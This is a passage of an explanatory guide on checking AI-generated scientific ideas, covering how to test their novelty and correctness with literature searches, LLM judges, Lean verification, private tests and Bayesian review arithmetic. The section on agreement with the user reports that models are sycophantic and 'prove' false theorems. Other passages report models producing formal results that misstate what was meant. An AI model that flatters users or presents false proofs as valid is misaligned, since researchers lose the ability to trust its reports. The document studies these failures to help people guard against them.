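Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried to counter this kind of behaviour through the agents' environment. In their system, Station, six agents based on Gemini, GPT and Claude models choose their own research directions and publish papers for one another. Each new agent works alone at first, without access to the others' findings. The agents have different roles, such as "creative" or "empirical", and their instructions encourage them to deviate from the mainstream.

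Du and Chung added a supervisor agent that makes the others keep to their chosen direction for a minimum period. They also added regular pauses in which each agent reconsiders whether its work is new and important. They then turned off web access and gave the agents the questions, but not the findings, from three recent AI papers. One question was whether a program that had learned a box-pushing puzzle makes plans internally.

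Station recovered 62.7% of the papers' findings on average, while the other systems tested recovered between 14% and 21%. Some of the models may have read the papers during training, but the other systems used the same models, so this wouldn't explain Station's lead. Without the supervisor and the pauses, Station's score on the puzzle question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the agents changed direction sooner. The additions were tested only on the puzzle paper, which Chung also helped write.

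These results show that agents do better when they persist, but not that telling them to be different helps. Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the pauses together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of telling agents to deviate from the mainstream. The score also rewards agents for finding what people had found, so an equally good but different discovery would get no credit. Some of Station's features may reduce variety. During the pauses, agents often have to take the viewpoint of a human researcher in the field, and GPT-5.5 writes every agent's reflections, whichever model the agent normally uses.

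The best evidence on whether the agents' departures were worthwhile comes from 24 proposals that didn't overlap with the puzzle paper's findings. One of that paper's authors gave 18 of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, saying they focused on minor details. This is one person's opinion, and an author may undervalue other approaches to the same question. Still, it suggests agents can easily find questions people haven't studied but have trouble telling which ones matter.

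In another test, Station did seem to produce something new when Du and Chung asked it to investigate why a language model trained on another model's number sequences can pick up that model's preference for cats. Its agents found that the effect was strongest when the trainable part of the model was neither very small nor very large, a result that human researchers reported independently at about the same time. The agents then found that training only the model's earlier layers restored the effect where it had failed. Du and Chung believe nobody had reported this before.

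### Where scientists use AI

A September 2026 report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT examined where AI helps scientists and where it doesn't. The researchers surveyed 637 scientists, 77% of whom used AI tools frequently or intensively, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. They recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted people who use AI more than the average scientist.

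About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the output.

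In addition, 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey gave more weight to an idea's probability than to its novelty. If every laboratory still tests only the idea at the top of its list, AI could increase the number of ideas that scientists consider without widening the range they test.

Theoretical work can have a backlog too, even though it needs no laboratory. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field to work on, without suggesting any ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced so much that the researchers estimated a full review would take them months. Much of it seemed to be small advances, like most published research.

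## Checking whether a model's idea is new

A laboratory with a backlog of suggestions from models can save months by checking which ones have already been published. A correct proof or a successful experiment doesn't show that an idea is new, because an old idea would pass the same tests.

In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Another AI system, Aristotle, rewrote the proofs in Lean, which can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that people had already solved some of the problems. Problem #397, for example, was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

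AI results that seem new often turn out to resemble earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises a public register of AI's work on Erdős problems up to June 30, 2026. For 57 problems, AI had produced a result without significant human help and nobody had found comparable earlier work. For another 24, people found such work only after AI had produced its result. Roughly three in ten results that first looked new were therefore not clearly new, and that share can only rise as people find more old papers.

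### Why earlier work is easy to miss

Earlier work may use different words, belong to another field or be missing from the main databases. A soil microbiologist who searches for "drought" could miss what food scientists know about bacteria that survive in dried milk. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) suggests that some solutions to supposedly open problems went unnoticed because they appeared in niche journals or little-read languages.

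The label "open" can also mislead. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao, who started the register, warns that many of the easier Erdős problems have never been studied seriously. Perhaps nobody has searched properly for existing solutions either.

Training adjusts a language model's parameters without recording where each thing it learns came from, so the model may reproduce an argument from its training text and be unable to identify the source. Asking the model whether its idea is original is therefore a poor test. Nobody has established whether GPT-5.2 Pro had learned from a solution to the 2012 question or worked out the proof independently. The Yang–Mills proof relied on earlier human work without proper credit.

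Models are much more useful for finding earlier work. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that two mathematicians used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the database didn't mark as solved. According to Scientific American, most of AI's help with Erdős problems has been of this kind. Readers can check this help by reading the paper the model found, but they have nothing to check when a model only labels an idea as new.

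### How wording changes a judge's verdict

Developers of systems that generate research ideas often use an LLM to judge which ideas are new. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several partners, tested how much such verdicts depend on how the judge is set up.

The researchers started with papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. A model extracted every passage in which a reviewer praised or disputed a paper's originality. The researchers then chose 154 accepted papers from the top tenth of their research areas, whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They also chose 145 rejected papers from the bottom tenth, whose reviewers had said the opposite. The judges saw only the abstracts, without the experimental results.

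Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied another 154 ideas. The researchers gave it the name of a research area and asked it to propose something novel, without access to the literature. They paired each idea with one of the 154 highly rated papers and assumed the human idea was more novel. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* calls these labels weak because nobody verified them individually. However, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas came from a model and chose the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs that the strongest LLM judge had got wrong.

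The table shows how often six judges chose the human idea, with a tie counted as half. The full prompt included a definition of novelty and a warning against crediting routine combinations of known methods. Each of the other prompts was a single short question.

| Judge | Full prompt | "Which did reviewers judge novel?" | "Which is novel?" | "Which did reviewers judge more novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
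| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 66% | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 96% | 77% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 100% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67% | 83% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 84% | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 95% | 46% | 63% |

GPT-5.4 was right 95% of the time when the prompt mentioned reviewers, but did slightly worse than chance when it didn't, a drop of 52.6 percentage points if ties count as failures. The two prompts produced different verdicts on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so this instability doesn't depend on the assumption that the human ideas were more novel.

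The 100% score is less impressive than it looks, because only the human ideas had been reviewed, so a judge that recognised a model-written idea could pick the other one. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in a common format to remove differences in style, and mentioning the reviewers still helped. But the content of an idea may also reveal that a model wrote it.

When both ideas came from people, the same change of wording lowered GPT-5.4's score by only about seven points. A developer who tested the judge on human papers, as most do, would have thought it fairly stable.

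Showing the judges five related abstracts helped some of them and made little difference to others. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, then reversed its answer after being shown separate papers on each concept. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, had no limit on searching, but it scored 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 did with the standard five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. These results may understate the value of searching, because the answer key consists largely of reviewers' opinions, and a judge would lose credit for finding a real forerunner that the reviewers had missed.

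Authors' claims of novelty may also affect the scores. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, examined 99,245 articles submitted to a British research assessment. ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles whose abstracts claimed novelty, and in 30 of 34 subject areas the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. Those articles may have been more novel, so this doesn't prove that the claims raised the scores. In Bao and colleagues' survey, LLM judges also rated models' hypotheses as more novel than scientists' own.

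### Disguised papers and ideas that came true

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested novelty checks on 1,060 research proposals, including ideas that researchers later published and copies of existing papers. The study relied more on publication dates than on reviewers.

To make the copies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each of 100 recent conference papers as a proposal for future work, in four versions. The most lightly disguised version changed "we did" to "we propose". The most heavily disguised one changed the starting point, order and names, but kept the central problem and method. Each check received a proposal and a list of about 20 earlier papers that included the original. Excluding papers with no usable list left 380 copies. The researchers also ran each check with the original removed from the list, and in those runs the check should have accepted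 the proposal.

For the new ideas, Sonnet 4.6 generated 3,000 proposals from 30 papers. The researchers kept 400 that contained at least one contribution found in papers published after March 2026 and no contributions found in the earlier papers. A good check should accept these proposals as new.

| Check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Copies rejected with the original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
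|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 99% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Several checks caught the copies mainly by rejecting nearly everything. ScholarEval accepted everything, but this may be weak evidence of how well it works, because Liu and colleagues had to choose its pass mark themselves. They did the same for ResearchAgent and AI-Scientist-v2.

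ARC compares keywords and titles without using a language model. On the full set of 400 copies, it caught 90 of the 100 with the lightest disguise and none of the 300 with heavier disguises. A researcher who searches only for the exact words in a model's answer is likely to miss heavily disguised copies too.

ClaimNov, the researchers' own check, splits a proposal into one to four claims and finds the most similar claims in earlier papers. A model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one on a scale from 1 to 5, and the program converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. It then averages these values, giving each match half the weight of the one ranked above it. For example, matches rated 5, 3 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0, so the claim's coverage is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/1.75, or about 0.71. A stronger model reads all the matches and decides whether any one paper already does substantially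 what the proposal suggests.

This prevents a proposal from being rejected just because one component is already known. Liu and colleagues inserted a known contribution into each of 100 apparently new ideas. ClaimNov still accepted 91, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent. However, ClaimNov's top match was the source of the inserted contribution in only 25 cases.

Annotators compared a small sample of 60 model-generated ideas with earlier papers and judged that 26 had already been done. ClaimNov rejected only one of those 26. The annotators also confirmed only 28 of 45 supposedly new ideas as new, so some of the other checks' apparent false alarms were probably justified. ClaimNov seems good at recognising a rewritten copy but poor at recognising the looser overlap that researchers are more likely to meet. The lists of papers were also short and, in the tests for copies, always included the original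 paper, so the test left out the hardest part of a real search.

### Training a model on citations

Another approach is to train a model on what scientists went on to use, with citation counts serving as a checkable measure of scientific taste. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, made 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same subfield and about the same date. In each pair, one paper had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. A model read both titles and abstracts, predicted which paper had more citations and received a reward if it was right.

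Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on test pairs of papers from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. A prediction counted only if it stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the papers. The trained model also did better on papers from 2025, after the training period, and at predicting reviewers' scores and online attention.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model to propose follow-up research. For each paper, the model wrote several ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, but three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the judge used in training hadn't been trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the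 improvement over an even 50% didn't depend on the citation data.

Demes (2026) points out in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* that citations are a better measure of whether people used a paper than of whether it contained anything new. If two papers present the same idea a few weeks apart and the later one becomes famous, the training data will favour the later one. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual idea may count as a failure if it takes ten years to catch on.

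The judge's accuracy also improved by about 8 to 12 points on pairs matched for topic or for author and institution, so it learned more than which topics were fashionable. It may have learned to recognise work that others can build on, which is valuable. But Tong and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model's ideas were newer or more varied, and training a model to predict what a field will cite does little to encourage ideas the field would ignore.

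Comparing proposals with later publications has a similar limitation, because a proposal that matches nothing may be either bad or an idea nobody else had. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with work published in 2026. The models matched researchers' broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches.

### A search for earlier work

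No automatic score settles whether a model's idea is new, so a researcher has to search the literature. It helps to restate the idea first without the model's terminology, then in the terms of each field that might have studied it. In the hypothetical drought example, a model suggests that an old virus in the bacterium's genome switches on a protective gene.

| Who might have studied it | Terms to search for |
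|---|---|
| Soil microbiologists | drought tolerance, drying and rewetting |
| Food scientists | desiccation survival, low-moisture foods |
| Specialists in bacterial viruses | prophage, lysogeny |
| Biologists who study dried animals and seeds | anhydrobiosis |

A model can suggest such terms quickly. It can also write search queries as plain descriptions instead of lists of keywords, and make some broad enough to find related work as well as exact matches, as a model did in Sternlicht and colleagues' search system.

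The researcher should then search for each component and for the combination. Here the components are viruses that switch on their host's genes and genes that protect dried cells. Finding papers on both doesn't show that anyone has connected them, and the Ai2 judge made the mistake of assuming it did. If a paper does connect them, the researcher needs to read it, partly because it may already report whether the idea worked. The search should include theses, patents and other sources outside research journals, because a search limited to journals could easily have missed the competition question behind Problem #397.

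Next, the researcher should ask a specialist in the field closest to the idea. For the drought idea, that would be someone who studies viruses in bacterial genomes rather than another soil microbiologist. A specialist may know an older name for the idea, or remember a result that nobody wrote up.

Finally, the researcher should record the databases, search terms, languages and dates, the people consulted, and the closest work found. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports such a search well. After an AI system solved the problem, the forum participant KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was credited with solving, looked for one and found none. The paper therefore states that nobody had found an earlier solution by the time of writing, and acknowledges that one might still exist.

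## Checking whether a model's answer is right when nobody knows it

An idea can pass a thorough search for earlier work and still be wrong. An open question has no known answer to compare against, so a researcher should first find out which checks are available. Different parts of an answer may need different checks. For example, only an experiment can test whether an old virus in the soil bacterium's genome helps the bacterium survive drought, but the researcher can recalculate an estimate of the number of survivors in an afternoon.

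### What a proof verifier guarantees

In Lean, a mathematician writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. But the kernel can't check whether the statement is the one the mathematician meant.

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives a simple example. If neither a nor b is negative, √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2. If an AI agent instead requires both numbers to be at least 1, Lean will accept a valid proof, but the theorem no longer covers numbers such as 0.5. Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so a version that requires only that a + b isn't negative would include a = 10 and b = −1, where it becomes 0 ≤ 4.5.

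They also audited ten projects in a campaign to find and formalise faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. The campaign's platform listed five as proved, but only three of those established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed numbers. In a separate session, a DeepSeek model wrote 21 theorems that Lean accepted but made no progress on the open problem it was working on.

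People checked Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis against four criteria, which *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) credits to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof met all four: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and independent checkers accept the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was in Lean's main library before the proof existed, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports compiling all 175,187 files and finding that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

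A researcher with a much smaller proof can do the same, starting with the statement. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of review by an AI. The agent kept leaving gaps in its proofs and proposing more drastic rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. If a model repeatedly fails to complete a proof, the statement itself may be wrong.

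Lean's acceptance also doesn't establish that an accompanying proof in ordinary language is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their written proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked the model to turn this proof into Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean had checked a different argument from the one they wrote.

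Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. One estimate in the paper requires four more derivatives of a function than it bounds, while the closest Lean version requires five. They don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong, but anyone who uses that estimate elsewhere is relying on a step that Lean hasn't confirmed.

### Recalculating an answer

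Some answers are easy to check, however hard they were to find. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that a polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches small volumes, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. Its determinant is a nonzero constant, but it sends two points, (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to the same point, so no map can reverse it.

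Checking this requires only arithmetic with fractions. The map's third coordinate is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which is 0 at the first point and 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the second. Checking the other two coordinates takes a few more lines. People had verified the result by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked it in Isabelle, a different proof system from Lean.

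Most calculations end in a number or formula that is harder to check. The researcher needs a second way to reach the answer, such as a simulation or a derivation from different equations. Asking the model to repeat its work may catch an arithmetic slip, but not an error in the starting point. If an agent uses the formulas for a five-dimensional black hole to answer a question about a four-dimensional one, a second run from those formulas will give the same wrong answer.

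Another useful check is to test the answer on special cases where the correct result is known. Suppose a population starts with a million cells, half the surviving cells die every five days, and a model's formula for the number alive after t days is 1,000,000/(1 + t/5). The formula correctly gives a million cells on day 0, half a million on day 5 and almost none after a very long time. But it gives 333,333 on day 10 instead of 250,000, and 142,857 on day 30 instead of 15,625. A single failed case shows that a formula is wrong, but a wrong formula can pass several, so it helps to include a case between the extremes.

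### Fixing a prediction before the experiment

An experiment is informative only if rival explanations predict different results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Adam, a robot built to study yeast genes, applied this principle automatically. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran them and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

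For the drought question, the researcher could compare three explanations.

| Experiment | The virus switches on a protective gene | The virus plays no part | Removing the virus damages the cells in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry normal cells | Many survive | Many survive | Many survive |
| Remove the virus, then dry the cells | Few survive | Many survive | Few survive |
| Remove the virus, switch on the gene artificially, then dry the cells | Many survive | Many survive | Few survive |

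The first experiment can't distinguish between the explanations. Only the model's explanation predicts few survivors in the second experiment and many in the third. Before starting, the researcher should write down how many survivors count as "few", how many times to repeat each experiment and which results would count against the model's explanation. Otherwise it is too easy to explain whatever happens, as models readily did when they rewrote their theories in Li and colleagues' study.

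The results also have to be real measurements. In *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026), the computational biologist Thomas Burger distinguishes between using a model's output as an idea to test and using it as data. A laboratory wastes time if it tests a poor drug candidate picked by a model, but a model that fills in missing measurements can add an effect that never occurred, and researchers may not notice. A researcher who lets a model estimate the missing survivor counts is no longer testing the model's idea independently.

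### Testing the model on private problems

Checking every answer thoroughly takes a lot of work, so it helps to know how often the model is right about similar questions. Researchers can test this better with unpublished results from their own notes than with published benchmarks, which may not cover their field.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on questions that researchers have solved but not published. In a trial in February 2026, anyone could try an AI system on the problems, but the organisers couldn't check whether people had helped the systems. For the next round, ten researchers each supplied a question. According to Nature, the organisers ran the models themselves and 30 mathematicians vetted the answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten basically right.

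Testing a model on ten problems gives only a rough estimate of its true success rate. The table shows the range of true rates statistically compatible with a score of 70%, at the 95% confidence level.

| Problems | Solved | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| 30 | 21 | 52% to 83% |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |

About 30 problems are enough to distinguish a model that is usually right from one that is usually wrong. Estimating how often a model is right to within about ten percentage points takes closer to 100. These figures apply when the problems are separate, so five versions of the same calculation shouldn't count as five problems.

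Judging whether one model is better than another also requires knowing which problems each one solved. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) asked models for Lean proofs of 53 recent results. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 19. If Opus solved everything Sol did and six more, two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large only about 3% of the time. If Opus alone solved 15 problems and Sol alone solved nine, they would produce one about 31% of the time.

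The private set should include ideas that failed and effects that turned out not to exist, because a set containing only successes can't measure how often the model endorses a mistake. The researcher should word each question as it would have been asked before anyone knew the answer, decide in advance what counts as correct, and keep the problems out of any service that trains on users' conversations. When an answer differs from the notes, the notes may be wrong, as they were when GPT-6 Astra corrected several physicists' solutions.

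Kagan-Kans quotes Raju, who says that contributors to the physics test had to give up a possible publication or do a small research project just to supply a private problem. An easier option is to draw questions from papers that appeared after the model's training ended and turn off the model's internet access. Dekoninck and colleagues build a new set of mathematics questions this way most months, which takes about $100 in model use and a day of human review.

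### Agreement with the user

A model may also endorse a mistake because the user seems to believe it, which is known as sycophancy. Preference training can reward this, because a rater who holds a false belief may prefer a reply that supports it to one that corrects it, and the reward model learns from that choice. If agreement adds one point to a reply's score and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.5, then at the optimum training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by exp(2), or about 7. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who traced sycophancy to human feedback and reward models that favour persuasive but untruthful replies.

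Petrov and colleagues tested whether models would try to prove false statements. They had a language model turn each of 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into a plausible but false theorem, and a former Olympiad medallist reviewed the theorems. Of the 11 models tested, GPT-5 "proved" the fewest false theorems (28.5%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 the most (70.1%).

GPT-5 was more likely to accept a false statement when the problem was hard for it. On the problems that asked for a proof, it "proved" 21% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47% when it couldn't. The second figure is more relevant to frontier research, where the model probably can't solve the problem either.

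The best models had improved considerably by late 2026. Dekoninck and colleagues built a test from claims in research mathematics that recent papers had refuted, and asked models to try to prove them. In the August edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 replies claimed a proof. Of these, 77 identified the statement as false and the other 91 admitted failing to prove it. This result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 28.5%, because the statements were different and a model asked to "try to prove" a statement can admit failure more easily than one asked to "prove" it.

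Other recent models did worse. The test gives three points for calling the statement false, two for admitting that the proof is incomplete or that the statement has been changed, one for changing the statement without saying so, and none for claiming to have proved it. A model that always admitted its proof was incomplete would therefore score 66.7%. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%. Argon had one of the lowest rates of guessing on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, so a model that guesses less than most about facts may still accept a false theorem.

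The wording of a question can greatly affect the answer. When Petrov and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check whether a statement was correct before proving it, its rate of false proofs fell by 34.4 percentage points. Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried to prove 55.5% of the false theorems when asked to prove them, but argued against them 97.7% of the time when asked to prove the opposite. An argument from such a model is therefore very weak evidence for the side it was told to support.

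A researcher should ask "Does the virus affect survival?" instead of "Why does the virus improve survival?", without saying which answer they hope for. In a separate conversation, they can ask for the strongest case that the virus has no effect, then compare the two arguments step by step. The new conversation matters because several weaker models accepted more false theorems when Petrov and colleagues made it look as if the models had proposed the theorems themselves.

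Models seldom predict that an effect is absent, so the researcher should also ask explicitly for null hypotheses. For the drought question, one might be that the bacterium survives no better than its relatives once all the cells have dried at the same speed. Asking for several unlikely explanations, as in Verbalized Sampling, can produce other hypotheses. All of these need the same tests as the model's first answer.

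### How much a favourable review is worth

If nearly all of a model's proposals are wrong, most of the ones that even a fairly good reviewer approves will be wrong too. Suppose a model makes 1,000 proposals, of which 1% are right, and a reviewer, human or AI, approves 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The reviewer will approve 9 right proposals and 99 wrong ones.

| Proposals | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
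|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Passed one review | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Passed a second, independent review | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Passed a second review that repeats half of the first reviewer's false approvals | 8.1 | 49.5 | 14% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds. The odds that a proposal is right start at 1 to 99. Each independent review it passes multiplies the odds by 9, because a right proposal is nine times as likely to pass as a wrong one. They become 1 to 11 after one pass and 9 to 11 after two.

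The second multiplication is valid only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both learned the same misconception from the same textbooks, the second will tend to approve the errors that the first missed. In the last row of the table, the second reviewer approves half of the wrong proposals that the first approved, so a proposal approved by both has only a 14% chance of being right. If the second reviewer repeats every decision of the first, the chance stays at 8%.

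Even models from different companies often share mistakes. Bastounis and colleagues describe how Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, after other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. When Lean users examined the translations, one reported that none of the statements in one book were accurate, although Meta's paper had claimed success for 56% of them. A second check is more useful if it can fail in a different way, such as a simulation run after a model has reviewed the equations.

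Making one review stricter can also be as useful as adding another. If the reviewer approved only 1% of wrong proposals and still approved 90% of right ones, a single approval would raise the chance that a proposal is right to 48%. A researcher can get the numbers for this calculation from a private test, including how often the reviewer approves ideas that the researcher knows have failed.

### Rejecting a right answer

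Every extra review also discards some right answers. In the example, the first review rejects one of the ten right proposals, and the two reviews together reject almost two on average. Whether the second review is worthwhile depends on how long each test takes. If each takes a week, testing everything that passed one review takes 108 weeks and covers nine right proposals, or 12 weeks per right proposal. Testing only what passed both reviews takes 18 weeks and covers about eight, or just over two weeks per right proposal. If tests take only minutes, it makes sense to skip the second review and keep the extra right proposal.

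Models tend to make different mistakes as reviewers. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test of whether models could recognise faithful translations of results into Lean. Of the translations that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved, 17.9% were weaker than the original result. GPT-6 Sol never approved a weaker version but recognised only 52.4% of the faithful translations. Its approval is therefore strong evidence that a translation is faithful, but its rejection is much weaker evidence that one isn't.

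An answer can also look wrong because it contradicts what everyone believed until recently. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, two days after the Jacobian counterexample appeared, whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open, which was reasonable given text written before the counterexample, but wrong. Showing a model the proposed counterexample and asking it to calculate its Jacobian determinant would be a better test than asking whether one exists.

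A human reviewer who rejects an unfamiliar answer should likewise be able to point to a false step, a failed special case or a measurement that contradicts it. If the only objection is that the answer seems implausible, the answer should stay on the list with a low probability, and the researcher can test it when a test would take little time or money.

### When no checker exists

Sometimes no proof, calculation or feasible experiment can settle a question, as in most of quantum gravity. Reviewers may then pass right and wrong answers at the same rate. If they do, a proposal with a 1% chance of being right still has a 1% chance after passing any number of reviews.

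The physicist may still be able to check parts of the proposal, such as whether a theory of quantum gravity agrees with general relativity at low energies. If the theory fails, the physicist can reject or repair it. If it passes, they should present any result as conditional on its axioms.

Experts can help by identifying the assumption they trust least, especially if they favour a rival theory. It is better to get their objections before telling them that a model produced the idea or what other reviewers thought. The researcher can then look for work worth doing whichever theory is right, such as a more precise measurement or a calculation that several theories need.

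The proposal should remain a conjecture. A useful record of it would include the assumptions, the model and prompts, the number of answers the researcher discarded, and the observation that would count against the idea, so that someone who later builds a better instrument knows what to look for.
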